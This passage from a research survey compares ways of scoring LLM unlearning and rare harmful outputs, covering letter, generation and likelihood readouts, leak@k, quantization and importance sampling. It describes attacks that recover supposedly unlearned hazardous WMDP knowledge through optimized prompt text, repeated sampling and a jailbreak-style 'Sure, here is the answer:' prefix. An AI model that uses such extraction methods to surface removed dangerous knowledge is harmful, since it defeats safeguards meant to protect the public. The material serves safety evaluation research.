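Feng and colleagues mostly tested the models after trying to restore the lost knowledge, so their figures don't measure how the unlearned models answer a plain question. In one experiment, they briefly retrained models unlearned with NPO or RMU. The models recovered roughly their pre-unlearning accuracy under letter scoring but not under full-answer scoring, where the shortfall was clearest for NPO. Some of this difference may come from the question format, because the full-answer version left the options out of the prompt.

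In another experiment, the researchers used an algorithm to optimize text that would draw out the forgotten knowledge, and added it to the prompt. The model then scored 53.9% by letters and 26.3% by its open-ended answers. An earlier study that they cite measured 29.9% by letters for an RMU model without such text and 64.4% for the original model. An evaluator using letters would conclude that the unlearning had mostly failed, while one reading the open-ended answers would be much less concerned. It is not entirely clear how the 26.3% was measured, because the caption of the matching chart refers to the task that the paper elsewhere defines as full-answer scoring.

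The 53.9% may also overstate what the model still knew. Feng and colleagues calculate that the added text could carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the correct letters for 55% of the questions. The answers could therefore have fit in the text, but the algorithm had worked from fewer than ten questions, so the text is unlikely to have contained the answers to more than a thousand others.

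A second test gives their warning more support. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP questions until it had memorized them, then optimized a piece of text on that copy. When they placed this text before the questions given to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Text optimized this way can therefore raise a model's letter score above what the model achieves without it, either by passing on information or by encouraging a good guessing strategy.

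The sharpest disagreement came from an experiment on Zephyr-7B. For each of the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject, the researchers searched for a short text that would make the model answer correctly. They defined a correct answer in three ways and compared how often the search succeeded on the original and unlearned models.

| Definition of a correct answer | RMU compared with the original | NPO compared with the original |
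|---|---|---|
| The correct letter beats the other three | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| The correct letter beats every other token | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| Greedy decoding writes the correct answer's text | Fewer | More |

Neither method achieved much by the first definition, but both looked effective by the second, with RMU slightly ahead. By the third, NPO had made the knowledge easier to extract than it was in the unmodified model.

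Even the third result depends on how one summarizes it. The researchers also divided the length of each answer by the length of the shortest text that produced it, so a lower ratio means the answer was harder to extract. On the biosecurity questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU. By this measure, NPO made extraction harder, though less so than RMU. The two summaries can disagree because a search can succeed on more questions and still need more text for the typical one.

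These results seem hard to reconcile with the gibberish that Fan and colleagues and Reisizadeh and colleagues got from NPO models. The search may explain part of the difference, since it looks for an input that makes the model write a given answer. The training data may have differed too. NPO is a loss function, and two models trained with it can behave very differently. In their retraining experiment, Feng and colleagues had applied NPO to the multiple-choice questions themselves and RMU to running text. If the same models were used here, the comparison between NPO and RMU is partly a comparison between forget sets.

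Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators report leakage separately for each answer format, since a model that reveals the knowledge in any format hasn't unlearned it.

### Unlearned models after quantization

Developers often quantize a model before they release it, and the rounding can undo small changes to the weights. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.32, 4-bit rounding with a step of 0.10 turns both values into 0.30.

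Fan and colleagues tested this on WMDP and on MUSE Books, a benchmark in which researchers train a model on a set of books and then try to make it forget them. MUSE scores answers to open questions about the books on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, forgotten books (lower is better) | NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| MUSE, forgotten books | RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
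| MUSE, retained knowledge (higher is better) | NPO | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| MUSE, retained knowledge | RMU | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| WMDP accuracy | RMU | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| MMLU accuracy (higher is better) | NPO | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| MMLU accuracy | RMU | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On MUSE, 4-bit quantization restored much of what NPO had removed. The RMU model appeared to forget even more after quantization, but its retained knowledge also fell by more than half, so it had probably just become worse at answering. Quantization changed almost nothing on WMDP.

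The table can't show that written answers reveal returning knowledge that letter scores miss, because the benchmarks differ in more than the readout. MUSE tests the removal of text that the model learned in a recent, separate round of training, while WMDP targets knowledge spread through the model's original training. The WMDP score also didn't rise after quantization, though it had plenty of room to rise if the knowledge had returned.

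In the same results table, *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting on some benchmarks by the average probability of the correct answer and on others by the word overlap between generated and original text. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, gets 0.000 on TOFU, the best possible score, when measured by probability. On part of the Hubble benchmark, measured by text overlap, it gets 0.988, almost the same as before unlearning. The benchmarks also use different models and facts, so a reader can't tell how much of this contrast comes from the readout.

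### Harmless questions close to the forget set

Unlearning should not affect a model's answers to harmless questions, including those related to the forgotten subject. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the readouts on such questions and included the original model's results on the same prompts. Its method, also called RA², alters internal representations as RMU does, but pulls activations toward those the model produces for nearby harmless text instead of toward a random vector.

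The researchers built two tests from MMLU. One inserts material related to the forget set into a harmless question. The other places a WMDP question before a harmless one and scores only the harmless question's answer. On 500 examples of each, they measured the summed log-probability of the correct answer and the ROUGE-L overlap between that answer and the model's greedy-decoded output. They also measured multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over ten training runs. All the models in the table are versions of Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT is a variant of RMU designed to be harder to undo.

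| Model | Inserted material: accuracy | Log-probability | Overlap | WMDP question first: accuracy | Log-probability | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | −3.52 | 15.00 | 55.9% | −10.99 | 27.91 |
| RA² | 56.9% | −8.17 | 16.24 | 42.2% | −11.00 | 20.99 |
| RMU | 52.6% | −8.30 | 15.25 | 29.5% | −14.72 | 18.13 |
| RMU-LAT | 46.7% | −39.81 | 9.87 | 24.5% | −95.42 | 5.48 |
| GradDiff | 47.3% | −673.02 | 0.00 | 27.1% | −757.97 | 0.00 |
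| Gradient ascent | 26.2% | −435.88 | 0.00 | 25.6% | −472.27 | 0.00 |

Given a WMDP question, RA² assigned the correct answer an average log-probability of −11.00, almost the same as the original model's −10.99. A likelihood test of this kind would show no damage. But the written answers overlapped with the correct ones by 7 points less, and multiple-choice accuracy fell by 14 points. The log-probability may have risen on some questions and fallen on others, leaving the average nearly unchanged, and the wrong options may have become more probable.

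In the test with inserted material, the scores disagree in the other direction. RMU made the correct answers about 120 times less probable on average (*e*^4.78), but the model's written answers overlapped with them as much as before. Overlap is a crude measure here, because the original model scored only 15 out of 100 for overlap on questions it answered correctly 61% of the time by multiple choice. Still, when a WMDP question comes first, the scores rank the models in broadly the same order, from highest to lowest: the original model, RA², RMU and RMU-LAT.

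GradDiff is the clearest case of a model that passes a letter test but is unusable. With the inserted material, it chose the correct option 47.3% of the time, slightly more often than RMU-LAT. When it had to write answers, all of them were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. This collapse was also visible in the log-probability of the full answer (−673), which can be computed without generating any text.

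## Studies that sample the same question many times

Generation scoring can mean grading a model's greedy answer, one sampled answer or the worst of many sampled answers, and the same model can pass the first test and fail the last. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models 313 harmful requests, none disguised as a jailbreak. For each request they collected one greedy reply and 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1, and a judge model graded them all.

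| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

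Judge errors matter more as the number of samples grows. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of requests even if the model never wrote any. The Olmo result suggests that this judge is more accurate, because an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 would explain the 17.9% even if every flagged Olmo reply was a mistake. The same rate couldn't explain Llama's 74.0%, although the judge may make more mistakes on some models' replies than on others.

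### Upper limits on the leak rate

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) was the first to evaluate the whole distribution of a model's answers instead of a single answer. It found that sampling recovered information that unlearning methods seemed to have removed under greedy decoding. The procedure samples *n* answers to one question and scores each from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak). It then computes one of four upper limits, which all hold with a chosen confidence for any shape of distribution.

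The first limit is for yes-or-no scores and bounds the probability that the next answer leaks. If none of the *n* answers leaked, it equals

1 − α^(1/*n*),

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 300 clean answers and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.99%, so 300 answers without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

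The second limit is for graded scores such as word overlap. It is an upper limit on the probability that an answer leaks more than a share *x* of the information, and it equals the share of sampled answers that did so plus √(ln(1/α) / 2*n*). The added term is 7.1 percentage points for 300 answers, and it takes about 15,000 answers to bring it down to 1 point. But the limit holds for every value of *x* at once. An evaluator who needs only one threshold, chosen in advance, can get a much tighter limit by turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts.

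The other two limits bound the average leakage and its standard deviation. For quick checks during development, Scholten and colleagues add twice the standard deviation to the average. If 1% of answers leak completely and the rest leak nothing, this score is 0.01 + 2 × 0.0995, or about 0.21, so rare leaks raise it much more than they raise the average.

All four limits apply to one question under one set of decoding settings, and they assume the grader makes no mistakes. Reisizadeh and colleagues add that the limits describe a single answer, while a user who wants the information can keep asking.

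### How leak@k works

Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* samples:

leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)]

Each *S* is the score of one answer, between 0 and 1, and can come from any grader. The simplest way to estimate leak@*k* is to draw *k* answers and take the highest score, but the result varies a lot between draws. A steadier method is to draw *n* answers, with *n* larger than *k*, and average the highest score over every possible group of *k*. For example, three answers that score 0, 0.2 and 0.9 form three pairs, whose highest scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.67.

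Nobody has to list the groups. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in ascending order, *s*₀ is zero, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the average equals

Σ (*s*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ₋₁) × [1 − C(*j* − 1, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)],

summed over *j* from 1 to *n*. The estimate is unbiased. For yes-or-no scores with *c* leaks among *n* answers, it simplifies to 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

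Suppose 2 of 200 answers leak, a rate of 1% per answer. A random 64 of those answers include neither leak with probability (136 × 135) / (200 × 199), or 0.461, so the estimated chance of at least one leak in 64 answers is 53.9%. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, gives 47.4%. It is too low on average, because overestimating the leak rate raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

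This estimate is very rough for a single question. Two leaks in 200 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3.1% (a 90% confidence interval), which means an 11% to 87% chance of at least one leak in 64 answers. Averaging over a benchmark's questions removes most of this noise. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated a 400-question measurement 25 times, the standard deviation of leak@128 was 0.007.

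### Results on TOFU and MUSE-News

TOFU consists of questions about 200 invented authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues took a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on all of them and applied several unlearning methods to make it forget 20. They sampled 200 answers to each of 400 questions about those 20 authors, at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, and graded the answers with an entailment model. The retrained model in the table was trained without the 20 authors.

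| Model | Greedy | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | not reported | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
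| RULE | not reported | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

For most of the models, the greedy score is close to the average over single samples, even though results on individual questions change a lot. NPO's greedy answers leaked on 19% of questions. Its sampled answers to those questions leaked only 62.4% of the time, while its sampled answers to the other 81% leaked 10.7% of the time. The two changes nearly cancel in the average, much as flips do in a quantized model's accuracy.

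Leakage also varies widely across questions. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, 16 samples per question would reveal 97.5% of the answers, but they revealed only 55.8%. Some questions leak almost every time and others almost never, so the average rate can't be used to predict how many answers a user would get by asking repeatedly.

The retrained model's row is the most important for interpreting the others. That model had never seen the answers, yet it produced a correct one within 128 samples on 62% of questions. It was probably guessing, since some answers, such as an author's genre, have few plausible values. Errors by the entailment model may also have contributed. A high leak@128 is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has survived unless it clearly exceeds the score of a model that never had the knowledge. NPO exceeds the retrained model's score by 0.12, and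 BLUR-NPO falls below it.

Which unlearning method looks better can depend on the number of samples. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one sample but slightly more often with 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings mostly stay the same as the number of samples grows, and this pair is an exception.

Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty in the table to make sampling less likely to draw the forgotten answer. It trains the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens when it answers questions from the forget set. In this experiment, the model leaked slightly more with the penalty than with NPO alone.

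RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples answers from the unlearned model, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains again, for three rounds. Its leak@128 of 0.041 is impressively low, but on TOFU the method trained on the test questions and chose the leaking answers with the same kind of entailment score used to measure leakage. It also leaves the model far less likely to guess right than one never trained on the TOFU authors, and strict unlearning isn't supposed to leave such a difference.

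On MUSE-News, a set of questions about BBC news stories, RULE's training questions didn't overlap with the test questions, and its advantage was much smaller. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. It rose from 0.23 at one sample to 0.94 at 128 for NPO, from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, and from 0.15 to 0.68 for RULE, which started from the BLUR-NPO model. Guessing affects this score too. When asked which bus number will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, the retrained model gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of its 64 answers.

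### How one unlikely token can release an answer

When a model has been trained to forget an answer, the answer's beginning can be unlikely while the rest remains likely once the model has begun it. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from MUSE-News, a question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, an unlearned model gave the digit "4" an average probability of 0.18. After the "4", the remaining tokens had average probabilities between 0.64 and 0.86. These averages come from only two answers that leaked the price, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

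The loss functions of some unlearning methods, such as NPO, penalize the probability of a whole text. Training can lower that probability by making a single early token very unlikely, even if the model would still complete the answer after that token.

Suppose the first token of a five-token answer has a probability of 0.01 and each of the others has 0.9. Greedy decoding will never produce the answer if another first token is more likely. A single sample produces it 0.66% of the time, and 64 samples produce it at least once 34% of the time. The answer's average log-probability per token is −1.01, equivalent to a probability of 0.37 for every token, which makes the answer look quite predictable. An evaluator could use these same five probabilities to report that the answer has been removed, leaks rarely, leaks often or is still stored in the model.

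The decoding settings determine how often the model samples the unlikely token. Many services use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with more samples when *p* was 0.2, even at temperature 1. At that setting, the most probable token is the only candidate whenever its probability is above 0.2, so sampling is almost greedy. When *p* was 1, leakage grew with more samples even at a temperature of 0.2.

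### What a computed probability adds

An evaluator can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion by drawing any practical number of samples. An evaluator with the model's weights can compute the probability of a particular harmful text in one run, however small that probability is. For example, a 20-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.3 has a total probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so an evaluator would need about 29 billion samples, on average, to see it once.

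The probability of one known harmful text is only a lower limit on the probability of the behavior, because other wordings count too. Samples without failures give an upper limit. If 300 samples contain no failure and one known harmful text has a probability of one in a million, the failure rate on that question is between one in a million and about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The lower limit also depends on the decoding settings. Suppose a harmful reply must start with a token that has a probability of 0.18, and the only alternative has 0.82. With *p* set to 0.8, top-p sampling excludes the harmful token. At a temperature of 0.2, without top-p or other truncation, the model draws it about once in 2,000 replies. A probability computed without these settings would greatly overstate the risk in both cases.

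Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability that a chosen token appears anywhere in a reply. They sample ordinary replies and, at each position, record the probability that the token comes next, stopping if it appears. They add up these probabilities for each reply, and the average of the sums is an unbiased estimate. If the token has a probability of 10⁻⁹ at each of 50 positions, every reply gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, whereas an evaluator counting appearances would need about 20 million replies, on average, to see one. No such sum exists for an event like "the reply helps with a crime", which depends on the complete text.

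### Combining samples with likelihoods

Importance sampling handles such events by using both scores. Angell and colleagues steer a model toward harmful replies, sample from the steered version, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves too often:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) Σ *h*(*y*) × P_original(*y*) / P_steered(*y*)

Here *h*(*y*) is 1 if a judge model finds the reply *y* harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the steered model gives harmful replies half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 1/5,000, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is about 0.0001. The method uses generation to find the many wordings of a harmful reply and likelihood to weight each one.

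The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison can't confirm that the method is accurate for much rarer events, because 10,000 samples usually contain none of them.

Importance sampling can also miss most of a risk without warning. Suppose a harmful reply has two wordings, each with a probability of 0.00005 in the original model, and the steered model writes the first half the time but the second only once in a million. Nearly every test of 500 samples will contain only the first wording and give an estimate of about half the true rate. In one test out of 2,000, a single sample of the second wording, with a weight of 50, will push the estimate above 10%, which makes the estimates correct on average even though the typical one is too low.

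Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the sampling model instead of steering it. Training makes the event more likely, while a penalty at every token keeps the model close to the original so that it doesn't produce only a few wordings. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token replies, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of tests, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even with training included, it was about 950 times as efficient.

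For common events, the training isn't worth the extra compute. Ordinary sampling took about one-sixtieth as much compute for an event that happened once in 400 replies. Most of the test events were appearances of particular tokens, whose probabilities gave the training a direct signal. A team that wants to estimate a harmful behavior would need a different signal, and Yang and colleagues warn that one that misses some forms of the behavior can lead to the same undercounting.

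### From tested questions to new ones

An accurate rate for one question is a poor guide to the rate for the same question in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million when they asked it for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst paraphrase of that request.

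Jones and colleagues address this problem in the forecasts described earlier by using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They often used the probability of one fixed harmful text as input, which misses other wordings.

Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. If a share *F* of questions have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new questions exceeds τ is 1 − *F*ⁿ. They estimated *F* from 30% of the paraphrases and reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, which involved forecasting for a set 100 times as large as the one they had measured.

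### Rare failures under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but it can still fail on a small fraction of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the most probable one. Wu and Hilton used three small models with one to four layers and ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each of eight kinds to establish the true rates, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events.

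Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for prompts that trigger a given token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits on ordinary prompts and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. They still see a need for extrapolation, because a triggering prompt can be practically impossible to find. For instance, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody could feasibly find a prompt that produces a given output, but the probability of that output would be easy to calculate.

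*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates before scoring them, which no evaluator could do in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no prompt that triggered them. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but usually overestimated. Parulekar and Liu's own method works on activations and approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

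The best method depended on how heavily the score penalized overestimates and underestimates. When it penalized them about equally, the staged method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. The older extrapolation method did best when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a test for catastrophic failures, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

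## Tests of the scores against models whose training is known

When two scores disagree about an unlearned model, researchers can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, because they don't know how much knowledge remains in the model. They can test the scores by training the models themselves, half with certain facts in the training data and half without. A good score should distinguish the two halves. Three studies have tested scores this way, and neither likelihood scoring nor generation scoring was consistently better.

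### How OpenUnlearning tests a metric

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) released more than 450 models and used them to test 12 metrics. The models are versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the target knowledge is the answers to TOFU's 400 questions about 20 invented authors.

Sixty of the models have a known training history. The 30 in the positive pool learned the facts about the 20 authors from the original questions and answers, from paraphrased answers or from biographies. The 30 in the negative pool were never trained on those facts. Some trained only on TOFU's other 180 authors, while others also trained on the target questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of random celebrities. These decoys make it harder for a metric to succeed just by detecting a familiar style of text. Each of the six training sets produced ten models, one for each combination of five learning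 rates and two stopping points.

A metric's faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the positive pool scores higher than a randomly chosen model from the negative pool. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The pools form 900 pairs, so a faithfulness of 0.79 means the metric puts about 190 of them in the wrong order.

For robustness, the researchers used roughly 400 unlearned models. They kept those that had lost no more than 20% of their general ability and that the metric itself classed as unlearned, so each metric faced a different selection. They then changed the models in two ways. Quantization to 4 bits adds no knowledge, so it shouldn't raise the metric. Relearning, a single pass of training on the forget set, should raise it no faster than in a reference model that never saw the forget set. A faster rise suggests that the metric had missed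 surviving knowledge. The two results are

*Q* = min(value before / value after, 1) and *R* = min(rise in reference model / rise in unlearned model, 1).

The paper prints the fraction in *Q* inverted, but in its text and charts an increase in the metric lowers *Q*, as in this version. If quantization raises a metric from 0.10 to 0.20, *Q* is 0.5.

Robustness is the harmonic mean of *Q* and *R*, and the overall result is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. The harmonic mean of two numbers, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), is closer to the smaller one, so it penalizes one-sided metrics, but less than one might expect. As Dorna and colleagues point out, a metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust. Its faithfulness would be 0.5, so its overall result would be 0.67.

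### Extraction strength and truth ratio

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the evaluator must supply before greedy decoding completes the rest word for word. If the answer has *n* tokens and the model needs the first *k*, then

extraction strength = 1 − *k*/*n*.

A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75.

Extraction strength is defined in terms of generated text, but one run over the supplied answer is enough to find *k*, the position of the last token that isn't the model's top choice. It therefore uses supplied text, as likelihood scoring does, but checks only whether greedy decoding would pick each token. Exact memorization uses the same information but reports the share of tokens that are the top choice. If only the 19th of 20 tokens isn't the top choice, exact memorization is 0.95 and extraction strength is 0.05.

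The truth ratio compares a paraphrase of the correct answer with a false answer of similar structure:

truth ratio = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false)].

Answer probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 give a truth ratio of 0.60. The ratio would still be 0.60 if both answers became a hundred times less probable, so, like letter scoring, it doesn't show when both probabilities fall by the same factor.

### Results for the twelve metrics

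In the table, the paraphrased metrics use a reworded reference answer, and jailbreak ROUGE starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:". The four membership tests use likelihoods to distinguish text in the model's training data from similar text outside that data.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
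| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
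| Membership, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranked first. Raw probability, the simplest likelihood score, and ROUGE, the simplest generation score, were both middling and only slightly better than a metric that gives every model the same score.

Quantization disturbed probability more than ROUGE, while relearning did the reverse. Quantization perhaps affected probability more because *Q* is a ratio. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 halves *Q*, but the greedy answer, and therefore ROUGE, might not change.

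The truth ratio separated the pools best, probably because of the decoys. A model trained on the target questions with wrong answers learns how such answers are worded, which can raise both its probability for the correct answer and its ROUGE score. The truth ratio compares two answers with similar wording, so much of this effect cancels.

### A metric based on activation patching

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, using pools of the same design. Their own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, tests for knowledge inside the model.

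The score uses the original model, which knows the facts, and a reference model trained without them. The evaluator runs the original model on a question with the correct answer supplied, then replaces its activations in one layer with the reference model's and records how far the log-probability of the answer's key phrase falls. The evaluator then does the same with the unlearned model's activations. If the second fall is as large as the first, the unlearned model carries no more of the fact in that layer than the reference model does. The layer's result is the ratio of the two falls, limited to between 0 and 1. The final score averages these results, giving more weight to layers where the first fall was larger.

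One example involved a model trained to answer "I don't know", with "historical fiction" as the key phrase. In layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299, but the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable. The logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into token probabilities, gave 0.801, which would have suggested that unlearning had mostly worked.

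| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Exact memorization | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
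| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.757 | 0.971 | 0.183 | 0.438 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.832 | 0.951 | 0.064 | 0.209 |

The eight membership tests, four of them rescaled against the reference model, scored between 0.677 and 0.790 overall. Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a good metric, since two other metrics that use them did worse than the logit lens. One based on gradients scored 0.716, and CKA, which compares the geometry of activations, scored 0.051.

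The Unlearning Depth Score is a likelihood score, since it measures the probability of a supplied phrase, but it measures that probability through an undamaged model. It may have a built-in advantage in the faithfulness test, because its scale is defined by a model trained without the target facts and the negative pool consists of such models. CKA uses the same reference but separated the pools poorly, so this advantage can't fully explain the score's result. A graded test also supports the score, since a 1B model trained without half of the forget set's facts scored 0.496. Developers often have no reference model, but Lee and colleagues found that leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of the 150 unlearned models (rank correlation 0.994).

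Extraction strength was again the best metric computed from a model's outputs alone. Most other positions changed, partly because Lee and colleagues replaced the robustness formulas. The original *Q* gives full marks when a metric falls after quantization, even if it fell because the model now writes worse text. The new version penalizes changes in either direction:

*Q* = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before).

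They changed *R* in the same way. The new formulas can't account for all the differences. When a metric rises, the new *Q* equals 2*Q*/(1 + *Q*), where the *Q* in the formula is the old value, so an average of 0.60 could become at most 0.75 on the same models, but Probability went from 0.60 to 0.924. The choice of models probably explains the rest. Dorna and colleagues ran the quantization test only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, where rounding is most likely to undo the change, while Lee and colleagues included higher rates.

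Faithfulness also varied between the two studies, although it doesn't depend on these formulas. The scores for probability and the truth ratio changed by less than 0.01, while exact memorization fell from 0.90 to 0.82 and ROUGE from 0.79 to 0.72. Small differences in either table are therefore weak evidence that one metric is better than another.

### Why BLEU ranked first for image-and-text models

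In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The target knowledge came from MLLMU-Bench, a set of profiles of invented people. The researchers built the pools of models much as Dorna and colleagues had, from six training sets at five learning rates. BLEU, a generation score based on how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference, performed best.

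| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.888 |
| Probability | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 | 0.887 |
| Membership, GradNorm | 0.813 | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| Membership, LOSS | 0.813 | 0.988 | 0.703 | 0.817 |
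| JS distance | 0.934 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| Membership, ZLib | 0.826 | 0.985 | 0.623 | 0.793 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.766 |
| Membership, Min-K | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.555 | 0.755 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.740 |
| Membership, Min-K++ | 0.586 | 0.753 | 0.297 | 0.493 |

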